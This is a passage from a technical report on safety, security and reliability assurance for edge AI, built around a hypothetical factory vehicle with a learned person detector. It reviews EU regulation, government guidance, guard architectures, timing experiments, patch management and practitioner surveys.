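If the manufacturer sells the vehicle in the European Union, the three laws that matter are the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act. Article 15 of the AI Act is the most relevant to a learned detector. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, still lists it among the requirements for high-risk AI systems. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers must state the systems' accuracy in the instructions. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

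Article 15 therefore brings reliability and security together, but it no longer applies directly to the factory vehicle. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. To avoid overlaps between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, it moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Machinery Regulation becomes the main technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

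AI in a medical scanner can still be subject to Article 15 itself, from 2 August 2028, because the Omnibus did not remove medical devices from the article's scope. High-risk uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as some biometric systems, must comply with it from 2 December 2027.

#### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Even without the future AI requirements, it connects safety with security more firmly than most of the standards do. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard, and a fault in their hardware or software must not lead to a dangerous situation. Machinery safety law therefore covers an intruder swapping the vehicle's AI model, so the manufacturer cannot leave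 the problem entirely to a security department.

The regulation requires adequate protection from "accidental or intentional corruption" for software and data that are critical for compliance. This requirement covers changes to the vehicle's model weights, whether radiation or an attacker causes them. The vehicle must also record evidence of any intervention in its software. The regulation doesn't specify how strong an attacker to assume or how many flipped bits the vehicle must tolerate. Tests with random faults would provide evidence only about accidental corruption.

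It is less certain whether the future AI requirements will cover the vehicle's detector. They apply to high-risk AI, which here means an AI system that is either a safety component or itself a machine, and that an outside body has to assess. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The vehicle's detector learned during training, but its weights stay fixed while it drives. A manufacturer could argue that it does not evolve, and a regulator could answer that the whole approach depends on learning. If the manufacturer is right, neither Article 15 nor the requirements that replace it might apply to the detector, although the general rules on control systems still would.

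#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. It requires manufacturers to assess cybersecurity risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and protect the integrity of data, programs and settings. They must also protect essential functions against flooding attacks, which on the vehicle would include attacks that delay the detector's result. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, with an early warning due within 24 hours.

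For the factory vehicle, the three laws give this timetable:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements |
| 11 December 2027 | The main requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 at the latest | New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

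A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The manufacturer still has to show accuracy and robustness separately. Now that Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery, it is unclear whether the new requirements will keep this shortcut for products like the vehicle.

#### Late standards

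Laws of this kind set broad goals and leave the technical details to harmonised standards. If a product follows a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's *Official Journal*, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules partly because these standards were late.

Mavroyiannos and colleagues mark eight of the 28 published documents they review as harmonised, including guidance on AI risk management and four documents on data quality. This label is not a legal guarantee, because European bodies can adopt an international standard without the Commission listing it in the *Official Journal*. Of the European drafts in the review, the one on trustworthiness had a vote forecast for 30 September 2026 and the one on evaluating computer vision for 2 September. A draft needs more than a successful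 vote to give a legal presumption of conformity.

The Omnibus lets machinery manufacturers use the relevant harmonised standards under the AI Act until the Machinery Regulation has its own on AI. This will help only once the AI Act standards exist. Until then, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to assess risks against current technical standards, and to take account of the state of science and technology to limit their liability. For the vehicle's detector, the current standards would include several that do not mention neural networks.

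### Two sets of government guidance

Government agencies have also published advice on AI in physical systems, but neither of the main documents is binding. In July 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued edge AI guidance for organisations of all kinds. The Centre describes the measures as a practical baseline and expects organisations to add further controls, including assurance controls, where a failure would be severe, but it does not specify what those assurance controls should be.

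The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence* introduces a document on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The centre prepared the document with agencies from the United States, Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider its use in operational technology, establish governance and assurance frameworks, and embed safety and security practices. Ordinary factories might be outside its intended audience, but the principles would suit them too.

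The joint guidance emphasizes assurance more, while the edge guidance has more detail about devices. For example, the edge guidance recommends signing model files, checking the signatures before loading, and testing the device with false sensor data. It also recommends that operators find every point where AI interacts with physical equipment and confirm that each has a safe fallback that works without the AI. The vehicle's laser scanner passes this check because it works without the detector, although a shared update link would still expose both to the same intruder.

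Some of the security advice could make a device less safe or reliable. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests that smaller organisations start with simple rules that automatically quarantine a device when it makes new outbound connections or its processor load suddenly rises. The factory vehicle could trigger both rules by uploading its logs. Quarantine would then take a healthy vehicle out of service, and could endanger people if it also blocked a remote stop command. The guidance recommends reviewing the rules to reduce false alarms, but it has no procedure for deciding when safety or production should take priority over isolation.

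### Which gaps remain?

Some gaps exist because documents are unfinished, and manufacturers mostly have to wait for them. No finished international specification contains general requirements for AI in safety functions, although TS 22440 is meant to provide them. A full specification on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together is still in preparation, as are the harmonised standards for AI. Physical tampering, by contrast, is deliberately excluded from TS 63074. The vehicle's engineers can find help in standards for secure devices, but they have to connect that material with machinery safety themselves.

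Publishing more documents may not supply acceptance criteria. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, and the Machinery Regulation requires "adequate" protection. ISO 21448 lets the manufacturer choose how much remaining risk is acceptable, and IEC 62443 lets the people responsible for a system choose its target security level. If the vehicle's detector still finds 95% of people when testers attack it with printed patterns, none of these documents specifies whether that is enough.

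This freedom is partly sensible, since a toy robot and a forklift should not have to meet the same limit. But committees have agreed on numerical targets for random hardware failures, where engineers agree on what to measure and how to calculate it. A score against printed patterns depends on which patterns the testers tried, so requiring a minimum score of 99% without fixing the test method would reward manufacturers who chose weak attacks. A committee would first have to agree on a standard test, perhaps for one type of machine at a time.

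Rules for resolving conflicts between safety and security are the least developed. IEC 62443 requires that security measures not harm essential functions, and TR 63069 gives guidance on trade-offs. Beyond these, no rule requires the safety and security teams to test the same configuration or specifies who decides when they disagree. Without favouring either side, a rule could require the teams to list every resource they share, measure it with all protections running, and name the person who approves the result. For the vehicle, the teams would run one timing test on the final board with the new encryption enabled.

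Existing standards arguably suffice if manufacturers apply them together. IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious acts, IEC 62443 shows how to protect a system against them, and the methods of ISO 21448 cover a camera that does not work reliably in low sun. A competent safety team would test the vehicle's final hardware and software anyway, and would notice late results. Manufacturers would also have to reconcile a new combined standard with the others. The committee behind IEC PAS 63325 seems to have partly agreed with this view, since it built on the existing safety and security life cycles instead of inventing a new one.

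The argument is convincing for the brakes, the timer and the update link, which are conventional engineering, but much weaker for the detector. TR 5469 concludes that existing standards for non-AI systems are not sufficient against inputs that make a model compute the wrong answer. Applying IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together doesn't solve this, because neither provides a suitable test.

How much the gap matters therefore depends on the vehicle's design. Engineers can assure the vehicle's safety largely with existing standards if the backup fails no more than once in 100,000 demands without the detector's help, and if no attacker can reach the backup through the detector or the shared link. If the vehicle needs the detector to meet that limit, the engineers have to develop and justify some of the acceptance criteria themselves.

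## Can the assurance survive deployment and updates?

A guard is a simpler component that checks or limits what the AI component can cause. A backup that can meet the safety limit without the detector's help is one example. If the safety argument relies on the guard alone, the operator can patch or retrain the detector after the vehicle enters service without repeating most of the safety tests.

### Trusting the model as little as possible

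In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that strong assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works, and that nobody understands a large neural network that well. Testing does not make up for this, because it covers only a fraction of the situations the network may meet. They accept that careful training and analysis can justify some trust in a model, but they prefer to guard it with a component that engineers can analyse fully. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they call this goal "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI".

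The guard needs its own information about the world. Suppose the factory vehicle's guard checked each planned movement against the detector's list of people. If the detector missed a mechanic, the list would be empty and the guard would approve the plan. Bloomfield and Rushby give the better example of automatic emergency braking in cars, which uses a simple sensor, such as radar, and equations for how the car moves. Engineers can assure it for a narrow range of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph.

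The factory vehicle's laser scanner can work in the same way. The guard compares the distance to the nearest object ahead with the stopping distance

d = v·t + v² / (2a),

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. At 1.5 m/s, with an invented reaction time of 0.2 s and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.05 m. The guard brakes if anything is closer than that plus a margin, so it does not need to recognise people.

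Such a guard also brakes hard for an empty cardboard box. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a middle layer that reacts earlier and more gently. It could slow the vehicle to 0.5 m/s when an unidentified object is three metres away, which would cut the stopping distance to about 18 cm. This layer can use machine learning because safety does not depend on it. It only has to make hard stops less frequent.

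### What remains to be shown

The engineers still have to show that the scanner detects people. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a laser-based guard for cars that is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the detection program. With invented values of k = 0.04 and b = 6 cm, the vehicle's guard would detect anything taller than about 10 cm at 1.05 m. That covers somebody lying on the floor but not a hand resting on it.

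The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles do not move towards the vehicle. A mechanic who steps out from behind a shelf 60 cm ahead is already inside the stopping distance. The factory therefore needs barriers or a lower speed limit near the shelves, and evidence that people cannot appear within the stopping distance. Bansal and colleagues tested their design only in simulation, with stationary obstacles and, in the main experiments, clear daylight.

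Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a guard for a real rover. A neural network steers the rover down a corridor while the guard, a simple program, checks distances measured by a laser scanner. As obstacles get closer, the guard limits the rover to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stops it until a person lets it continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard ordered a stop within 100 ms. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, and the guard slowed the rover near the walls.

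These demonstrations took place in one building, so they don't provide a failure rate. The simulated attacker changed only the network's output and did not try to reach the guard, which had no internet connection.

### When guard and model share a device

An edge device has little space and power, so the guard may have to share hardware with the model. Nesti and colleagues ran both on one chip and separated them with a hypervisor, a small program that gives each its own processor cores and memory. This protects the guard from a crash or an intruder on the model's side, as long as the hypervisor is sound.

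The rover's guard and neural network use the same laser distances, so steam or a dirty lens could mislead both. A scanner that fails at random might miss one person in 1,000, but an attacker who can make the aisle look clear can prevent the guard from ever braking. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns mobile networks, points out that earlier guarantees assume the monitor makes either no errors or random ones.

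Shared software can cause the same problem. Bansal and colleagues prove that a guard loses its guarantee if it relies on a learned program that also feeds the detector, because one error can then hide an obstacle from both. They allow the guard to use a learned program that is independent of the detector. In their design, the guard uses learned lane detection to avoid braking for obstacles in other lanes. This reduces needless stops but somewhat raises the risk of collision if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together.

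Models running on separate parts of a processor can still slow each other down if they share a power supply. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* describes a test of two models running side by side on a Jetson Orin Nano, each on half of the graphics processor. Their combined power draw approached the board's 20 W limit, the clock speed fell to about half, and results arrived late. On a larger board with more power, the same division gave almost ideal isolation.

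A small separate processor for the vehicle's guard, with its own sensor and power supply, would avoid most of these problems, but not the shared update link, which dominated the risk in the attack-fault tree. To address that, the manufacturer could require a cable and a separate key to change the guard's settings.

### The timing isolation experiment

*Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (Swami, 2026) tested whether a busy processor delays a model's results. Swami ran the same image classifier on either the graphics processor or the general-purpose processor of a Jetson Orin Nano Super. Each condition had ten trials of 500 inferences.

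Swami loaded the general-purpose processor to 25, 50, 75 and 100%. In a combined test, Swami loaded the processor to 75%, filled half the memory, kept four Bluetooth connections open and wrote to the disk. The deadline was 100 ms. The table shows some of the latencies.

| Condition | Graphics processor, mean | General-purpose processor, mean | General-purpose processor, slowest 1% took at least |
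|---|---|---|---|
| No extra load | 10.6 ms | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| 25% processor load | about 10.6 ms | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| 75% processor load | about 10.6 ms | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |
| Combined load | 10.6 ms | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

At 25% load, at least one result in a hundred was late, even though the mean latency was only 33.4 ms. An accuracy test would have missed these delays because the answers hardly changed. Over 107,500 inferences, no class probability differed by more than 0.025 from its value without load. Swami therefore proposes that manufacturers test stability and timing together before a device goes on sale.

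The experiment is good evidence that correct answers can arrive too late, but it doesn't show that either version is safe. It compared each answer with the model's own earlier answer, so a consistently wrong result would have passed. The images were ordinary photographs, there was no medical device or patient, and the 100 ms deadline was only a representative figure.

The cause of the difference is also uncertain, because the two versions used different software and number formats. Swami accepts that isolation alone may not explain the gap. Running up to four other models on the graphics processor had no visible effect, but it did in the isolation study on a similar board. This may be because the models in that study ran at their maximum speed and reached the power limit.

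### A guard inside the chip package

Kurshan, Xie and Franzon (2025), in *3D Guard-Layer*, propose putting the guard on a second layer of silicon, stacked directly on the AI chip or placed beneath it. Short vertical connections would let the guard monitor temperature, power use and activity in individual blocks of the chip. The layer would also contain "shadow" AI models that take over when the main model seems compromised, and a software agent that checks compliance with local regulations.

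Kurshan and colleagues do not report a prototype or a simulation of the design. They estimate that the vertical connections would take up less than 0.5% of the chip's area, and that the layer would add between 3.75% and nearly 60% to the cost, with the highest percentage for the cheapest devices. These estimates do not cover how many attacks the guard would detect or how often it would raise a false alarm.

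The design also differs greatly from what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Its shadow models would keep learning about new attacks, so assuring the guard might be as hard as assuring the model it protects. The guard gets detailed measurements because it is so close to the chip, but this also exposes it to the same heat as the chip.

### Tasks without a simple check

A distance measurement can help keep a vehicle from hitting people, but no comparable measurement can show whether a medical scanner has missed a tumour. A checker would need much the same skill at detecting tumours as the model it checks. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for perception may itself need AI, and want it to be different from the main system. The benefit of this difference is hard to show in a particular case, because both models may make errors on the same images.

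A monitor can instead look for signs that the model is behaving abnormally. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes a circuit that tracks eight quantities during each inference, such as image brightness, the largest value in one layer and the model's confidence. The circuit raises a flag if any of them leaves the range seen with an undamaged model.

When the circuit could observe several inferences in a row, it reliably detected corrupted weights that reduced accuracy. It mostly failed to distinguish unfamiliar images and adversarial examples from normal ones. The researchers limited false alarms to 1% of images, which at ten images a second would still mean one false alarm every ten seconds. Combining flags from several inferences reduces false alarms when a fault persists, but the circuit has only one chance to detect a single misleading image.

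Where no good check exists, engineers can limit what the model's output can cause. A hospital could use the scanner's model to decide which images a radiologist reads first, while the radiologist still reads all of them. If the model missed a tumour, this would only delay the diagnosis, provided the radiologist did not become careless about images at the end of the queue.

### Why patches conflict with safety evidence

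Suppose that somebody publishes a flaw in the software library that runs the vehicle's detector. With invented test results, the following months might look like this:

| Day | What happens | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The flaw becomes public | The security claim no longer holds for any vehicle |
| 3 | The supplier releases a corrected library | The operator could close the gap |
| 4 | Tests show that the slowest result has risen from 92 to 97 ms, and a few images get a different answer | The evidence from the joint trials no longer describes the patched vehicle |
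| 154 | New joint trials reach 300,000 demands | The safety claim has full support again |

A patch can change the detector's outputs even if the weights stay the same. An updated library might add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. A score of 0.5001 could become 0.4999 and fall below the threshold for "person".

Between days 4 and 154, the operator can drive vehicles with a known flaw, drive vehicles without complete safety evidence, or stop the fleet. While engineers test the patch, the factory may reduce the risk by blocking the vulnerable connection at its wireless access points, as the cellular provider did on its network for the Jeep.

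Offline vehicles make the problem last longer. If six of the forty are in storage when the patch arrives, they keep the old library. Their safety evidence is still valid but their security evidence is not, while the patched vehicles may have the opposite problem. When the stored vehicles reconnect, they are exposed until the update is complete. The operator needs valid evidence for every version in use, or a rule that outdated vehicles may not drive.

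Fierce Sensors' *Edge AI survey finds most pilots fail to reach full rollout* reports a 2026 online poll in which 73% of practitioners agreed that problems such as updates, drift in accuracy and inconsistent versions help prevent successful rollouts. Only 74 people completed it, so the percentage is a rough indication of opinion.

### Renewing only part of the evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby want assurance to be continuous and incremental, so a patch to the library should reopen only the claims about the detector and its timing. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* proposes giving each component a "Digital Dependability Identity", a file that links its assurance case to models of its hazards, its design and how errors spread. An engineer could use the links to find what a patch affects. The paper has no results on how much work this saves.

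Replaying recorded images could save most of the 150 days. Suppose the engineers kept 20 images from each of the original 300,000 demands. At 45 ms per image, one board can run all six million through the patched detector in about three days. If every answer is the same as before, the old trials are still evidence of the detector's accuracy, and the engineers only have to repeat the timing tests. If some answers differ, they can examine those scenes first. However, the factory would have to store and protect millions of images of its workers.

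A separate guard could reduce testing even further. If the guard meets the safety limit alone and the patch cannot affect it, the joint trials are unnecessary, and a slower or less accurate detector is mainly a reliability problem. The engineers still have to show that the patch cannot affect the guard, which is much harder if the guard and the detector share a chip.

### Changes approved in advance

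In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future changes together with the device. Congress created this option in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI in December 2024. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

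A similar plan for the factory vehicle could allow monthly retraining on new images from the same hall. The operator would release a new model only if it missed no more people than the old one on a fixed set of test scenes and met the deadline on every type of board. The plan would also have to set a sample size, because a test with 3,000 scenes could easily fail to detect an increase from 1 to 2 misses per 10,000.

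Such plans work best for changes that the manufacturer can foresee, and no one can foresee the details of a security flaw that hasn't been discovered yet. Separate FDA guidance says that a change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity usually needs no new clearance if it has no other effect on the device. The manufacturer must still check whether a patch has other effects, so the timing and accuracy tests remain necessary.

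### Update rules for road vehicles

Two United Nations regulations, in force since January 2021, cover updates to road vehicles in the countries that apply them. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles for cyberattacks and new vulnerabilities after sale, and to deal with them within a reasonable time. Regulation 156 requires a system for managing software updates. Neither regulation applies to the factory vehicle, but its operator could copy the procedures they require.

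Under Regulation 156, a manufacturer must identify which other systems depend on the software it is changing and check that the update suits each vehicle's last known configuration. It must also assess whether the update affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extended approval before releasing it. For the factory vehicle, this procedure would mean checking whether the vehicle still meets the 100 ms deadline after a change in the detector's library.

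Under the regulations, security and safety staff work together on each update, but the regulations do not specify how many trials a new perception model needs. The phrase "reasonable time" also leaves it unclear how long a manufacturer may keep testing while a known flaw remains in its vehicles.

### Staged release and rollback

An operator can install an update on a few vehicles first. Two of the forty would together face about 700 demands in a week. If neither failed to stop, the operator could be 95% confident that the failure probability was below about 1 in 230, which is far short of showing the required 1 in 100,000. Reliability problems show up much sooner. If each vehicle normally makes ten needless stops per shift and works one shift a day, the two vehicles make about 140 needless stops in a week, and an increase to 210 would be obvious.

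Staging therefore catches crashes, overheating and other frequent problems, but not rare misses. It also leaves the other 38 vehicles without the patch for a week. For an urgent security patch, the operator might shorten the trial to a day and rely more on recorded images.

If the update causes problems, the operator may want to restore the previous version, but that would bring back the security flaw. Many devices refuse to install older software because an attacker could otherwise load an old version with a valid signature and a known flaw. Regulation 156 requires vehicles to be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state when a wireless update fails or is interrupted. It does not specify what to do when an update installs correctly but then performs badly.

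Releasing security patches and new models separately lets the operator go back to the old model while keeping the patched library. Engineers have to test that combination before they need it, because the old model has never run with the patched library.

### Field monitoring

Inputs drift even if nobody changes the software. Pittorino and Roveri (2026) warn in *From Edge AI to Adaptive Edge AI* that a model may become less accurate while remaining just as confident, and that the risk is often concentrated in short periods of, for example, low light or lost connection. A monthly average could hide these periods, so the operator should also look at the worst hour.

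The guard can provide much of the data. Whenever it stops the vehicle for a person the detector missed, it reveals a detector error without anyone having to label the images in advance. At a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, a fleet that faces 2,000 demands a day would record about 14 such events a week. If new work clothes doubled the rate, the operator would probably notice within two or three weeks.

This method cannot count the people whom both the detector and the guard miss. The operator would learn of those failures from near misses or injuries.

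Recall records for medical devices suggest that problems emerge after approval. Swami cites a study of 950 AI-enabled devices cleared by the FDA, 60 of which had 182 recalls between them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The figures do not show how many of the problems came from drift or updates, or how many would have been caught earlier with better monitoring.

### Devices that adapt their own models

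Pittorino and Roveri go further and argue that an edge device in long-term use has to adapt, because its surroundings and the power and time available to it keep changing. They accept that a fixed model may be adequate in a tightly controlled setting, such as factory inspection under constant light. Adaptation can mean changing the model itself or changing how it runs, for example by using lower precision when the battery is low.

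Engineers can test a short list of operating modes before release. But if each vehicle retrains its own detector, the factory soon has forty different models. One vehicle meets about 50 demands a day, so collecting 300,000 would take more than 16 years, even if its model stopped changing.

Self-training also weakens other parts of the case. The operator's signature no longer covers the weights in use, and a monitor that compares them with a clean copy may flag learning as an attack. A vehicle that learns from its own labels may mistake a crouching mechanic for an empty aisle and become more confident in the mistake. An attacker could encourage this by repeatedly showing it misleading scenes. Pittorino and Roveri list guarantees for models that change under drift as an open problem, partly because the device's own actions affect which data it collects.

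The vehicle could instead send selected images to the operator, who would retrain one model centrally, then test and sign it. This is slower and gives up some privacy, but the factory then has only one new version to justify. If local adaptation is essential, the manufacturer can restrict it to a few settings within tested limits, keep the guard fixed, and let the vehicle return to its last approved settings when the guard starts to intervene more often.

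## Why does practice still treat the concerns separately?

An operator can return a vehicle to its last approved settings only if somebody knows what the approval covered. That knowledge is often spread among the person who trained the detector, the person who timed it on the board and the person who tested the update link. For about twenty years, researchers have proposed ways to connect this work, but companies seem to use them rarely.

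### Is combined assurance really underdeveloped?

A good way to find out would be to collect studies on assuring AI, note which concerns each covers, and count those that examine how two or more concerns affect one another. No review seems to have done this for edge AI, and existing counts measure other things.

Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, mapped 1,794 studies on the reliability and scalability of cloud and edge systems. Of the 301 studies in the AI group, 64 concern edge AI, and only 15 of those mention running a model on the end device itself. Edge AI's share of the group mostly reflects how Balasubramanian drew the categories, since the rest of the group covers AI agents and robots. The map cannot show how often researchers combine concerns, because it leaves out work that addresses only security, and work on hardware faults in neural-network accelerators,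 which includes much of the research on flipped bits. Its coverage is also uncertain, because the database search found only 21 of 62 relevant studies from an earlier search.

The map is more informative about how researchers test their ideas. Among studies of mechanisms such as fault tolerance and scheduling, 10.3% of edge studies used production data or a production system, compared with 15.5% of cloud studies. One of the rare field reports describes an edge AI system for keeping wild animals away. The system ran out of energy within 24 hours because its solar and optical design failed in fog and condensation, and because the wrong animals kept triggering its graphics processor. An attacker could have disabled the system by triggering the processor on purpose, but a reliability team would not normally look for that.

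*Literature Landscape of Government, Academic, and Industry Efforts* (Oh, Chin and colleagues, 2026) classified 54,628 AI papers from 2021 to 2025. Only 16.8%, or about 9,200, addressed any aspect of trustworthiness, reliability or security, and almost all of those covered algorithms and their implementation. No paper dealt substantively with mission assurance, which means ensuring that a system keeps performing its essential functions under adverse conditions. The 16.8% includes papers on a single concern, so the share that combines concerns must be smaller. An independent check of the gap would be useful, because one of the researchers, William Young, helped develop STPA-Sec, and the team recommends a method that includes it.

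An older review comes closer to counting the studies that address these concerns together. *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems* (2021) assigned quality goals to 190 of 248 studies, with an average of 1.5 goals per study. Safety was a goal in 74 studies, robustness in 40, reliability in 25 and security in 19. At most 19 of the 190 studies (10%) therefore had both safety and security as goals, and those may have treated the two separately, without examining how they interact.

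Outside AI, joint work is much more common. *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025) reviewed 213 publications on how safety and security affect each other and found a sharp rise in such work in recent years. As early as 2004, Pfitzmann predicted that the two fields would merge. Steiner and Liggesmeyer presented their combined method in 2013 at a workshop of SafeComp, a computer safety conference that still holds workshops on such subjects. By 2015, Kriaa and colleagues could already compare many combined methods.

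Joint analysis of safety and security is therefore an established research field, but researchers study the effect of security on safety much more often than the reverse. They also study conflicts between the two much more often than measures that help both, such as the signature check that also catches a damaged download.

Assurance cases have a more divided history. *Security Assurance Cases* (2020) was, as far as its authors knew, the first systematic review of security cases; earlier reviews had covered safety cases. A later thesis, *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), collects studies of security cases for road vehicles and medical devices. Even accounts that combine concerns may leave out safety. Sen and Dasgupta base trustworthy edge AI on three interdependent properties: security, privacy and resilience.

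The claim that combined assurance is underdeveloped is therefore too broad for safety and security in general. It is more convincing for a device with a learned component, where the assurance argument also has to cover reliability and timing.

### Carrying results from tool to tool

According to *Edge AI Systems Verification and Validation* (2025), methods for testing ordinary software and hardware don't fully suit a system that also contains a learned model and its data. The factory vehicle's engineers therefore need several kinds of tools, and each specialist needs to know how the others got their results.

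| Step | Typical result | What the next person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The detector must answer within 100 ms | Which hazard the limit prevents |
| Hazard and threat analysis | Flooding can delay the answer | Which tests must include flooding |
| Fault injection | Accuracy with flipped bits | Which bits, and in which version of the model |
| Robustness testing | Accuracy on altered images | Which attack, and how large a change |
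| Timing analysis | The slowest answer took 92 ms | Which board, power setting and protections |
| Assurance case | Claims with evidence | Whether all the evidence describes the same vehicle |

If the tools don't share a format, somebody has to copy the results into the assurance case by hand, and the details in the last column are easy to lose. Readers can't tell from "92 ms" whether the encryption was running, or from "95% accuracy under attack" whether the testers used the compressed model. Compression matters because, as Savva, Demirel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems*, adversarial training becomes much less effective when developers reduce a model's parameters from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers.

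For a changed model to flag every claim it affects, a program would need these links:

1. Each model file has a fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents that changes whenever a weight changes.
2. Each test result records the fingerprint, the board, the software library and the settings.
3. Each piece of evidence in the case points to its test results.
4. Each claim points to its evidence and to the other claims it relies on.

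If the operator retrains the detector, its new fingerprint no longer matches the one in the joint trials (E1), the two-week logs (E5), the timing measurements (E6) or the record of misses and needless stops (E7). The program then reopens the claims that depend on this evidence (G2.1, G4, G5.1 and G5.2), followed by every claim above them, up to G1. It does not change the braking trials.

The program could still miss G5.3, which limits how many vehicles an attacker can stop by flooding the network from one access point, if the engineers linked that claim only to the network and the timer. If the new detector needs 97 ms instead of 92, a delay of just over 3 ms is enough to trigger the timer, so the same flood may stop more vehicles. The program can follow only links that somebody has recorded, so the engineers still have to analyse the concerns together first.

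Engineers can also record too many links. If they attach every test to the vehicle as a whole, each small change reopens the entire case, and people soon stop reading the warnings.

Companies had trouble tracing the effects of changes long before edge AI. *System Safety Practice* (Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 2018) summarises several older studies. Borg and colleagues interviewed 14 safety practitioners, who felt overwhelmed by the information they needed to assess a change and struggled to trust and update earlier assessments. De la Vara and colleagues surveyed 97 practitioners and found that tools gave them too little support. Huber and colleagues interviewed eight automotive safety and security practitioners and found significant deficits in tracing how security changes affect safety.

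#### The AMASS platform

AMASS, a European research project that ran from 2016 to 2019, built an open-source platform that combines much of this work. The platform supports several concerns, including safety and security. Engineers can use it to model a system's components, manage evidence, track compliance with standards and write assurance cases. They can also specify what each component guarantees and what it assumes about the others, much as the vehicle's teams do in their table of agreements.

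AMASS was designed for cyber-physical systems in general, so the vehicle's engineers would still need other tools to flip bits in the detector's weights or attack the detector with printed patterns. They would then have to connect those results to AMASS. AMASS also combines several open-source tools. A factory that wanted to rely on it for the life of its vehicles would first have to check that somebody still maintains each tool and keeps them all compatible.

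### What practitioners report

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases and had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. They recruited the interviewees from their own professional contacts, and 13 of the 19 were in North America, so the sample may not be typical.

Sixteen of the 19 had prepared a case mainly about safety, and four had prepared one mainly about security. Eleven had worked on cases that mixed many attributes, such as reliability, availability and fitness for purpose, so cases that combine attributes are not rare. Only two said they had worked on a case that mixed safety with security, and one of them described a negative experience. The researchers' list of attributes in the mixed cases also includes safety and security, so the true number may be higher.

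An older survey by Gleirscher and Nyokabi reached 124 safety practitioners online between July and September 2017, and up to 95 answered the questions about security. At least 65% agreed that safety and security practitioners rarely interact when they write requirements, and at least 65% said the same about assurance. Similar majorities considered the lack of collaboration hazardous and inefficient. Only about a third thought safety was a prerequisite for security.

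These answers show how one profession saw the other, since only three respondents worked in IT security and only four knew methods for assessing security threats. The situation may have improved since 2017, because carmakers now have cybersecurity rules to follow. However, *Embodied AI in Action* (2026), which reports on a panel at an engineering congress, still describes AI development, systems engineering, safety, operations and policy as disciplines that have historically worked apart. A panel's impression is weaker evidence than a survey, but this one supports the same conclusion.

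People who build AI models divide up quality differently. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, interviewed 15 AI practitioners in five countries and then surveyed 50. They asked about nine attributes, including correctness, robustness, efficiency and privacy, and placed both safety and security under robustness. Twelve of the 15 interviewees rated robustness very or critically important, but we cannot tell whether they had noisy images, attackers or injuries in mind. A single "robustness" score for the factory vehicle would have the same weakness as any other total score.

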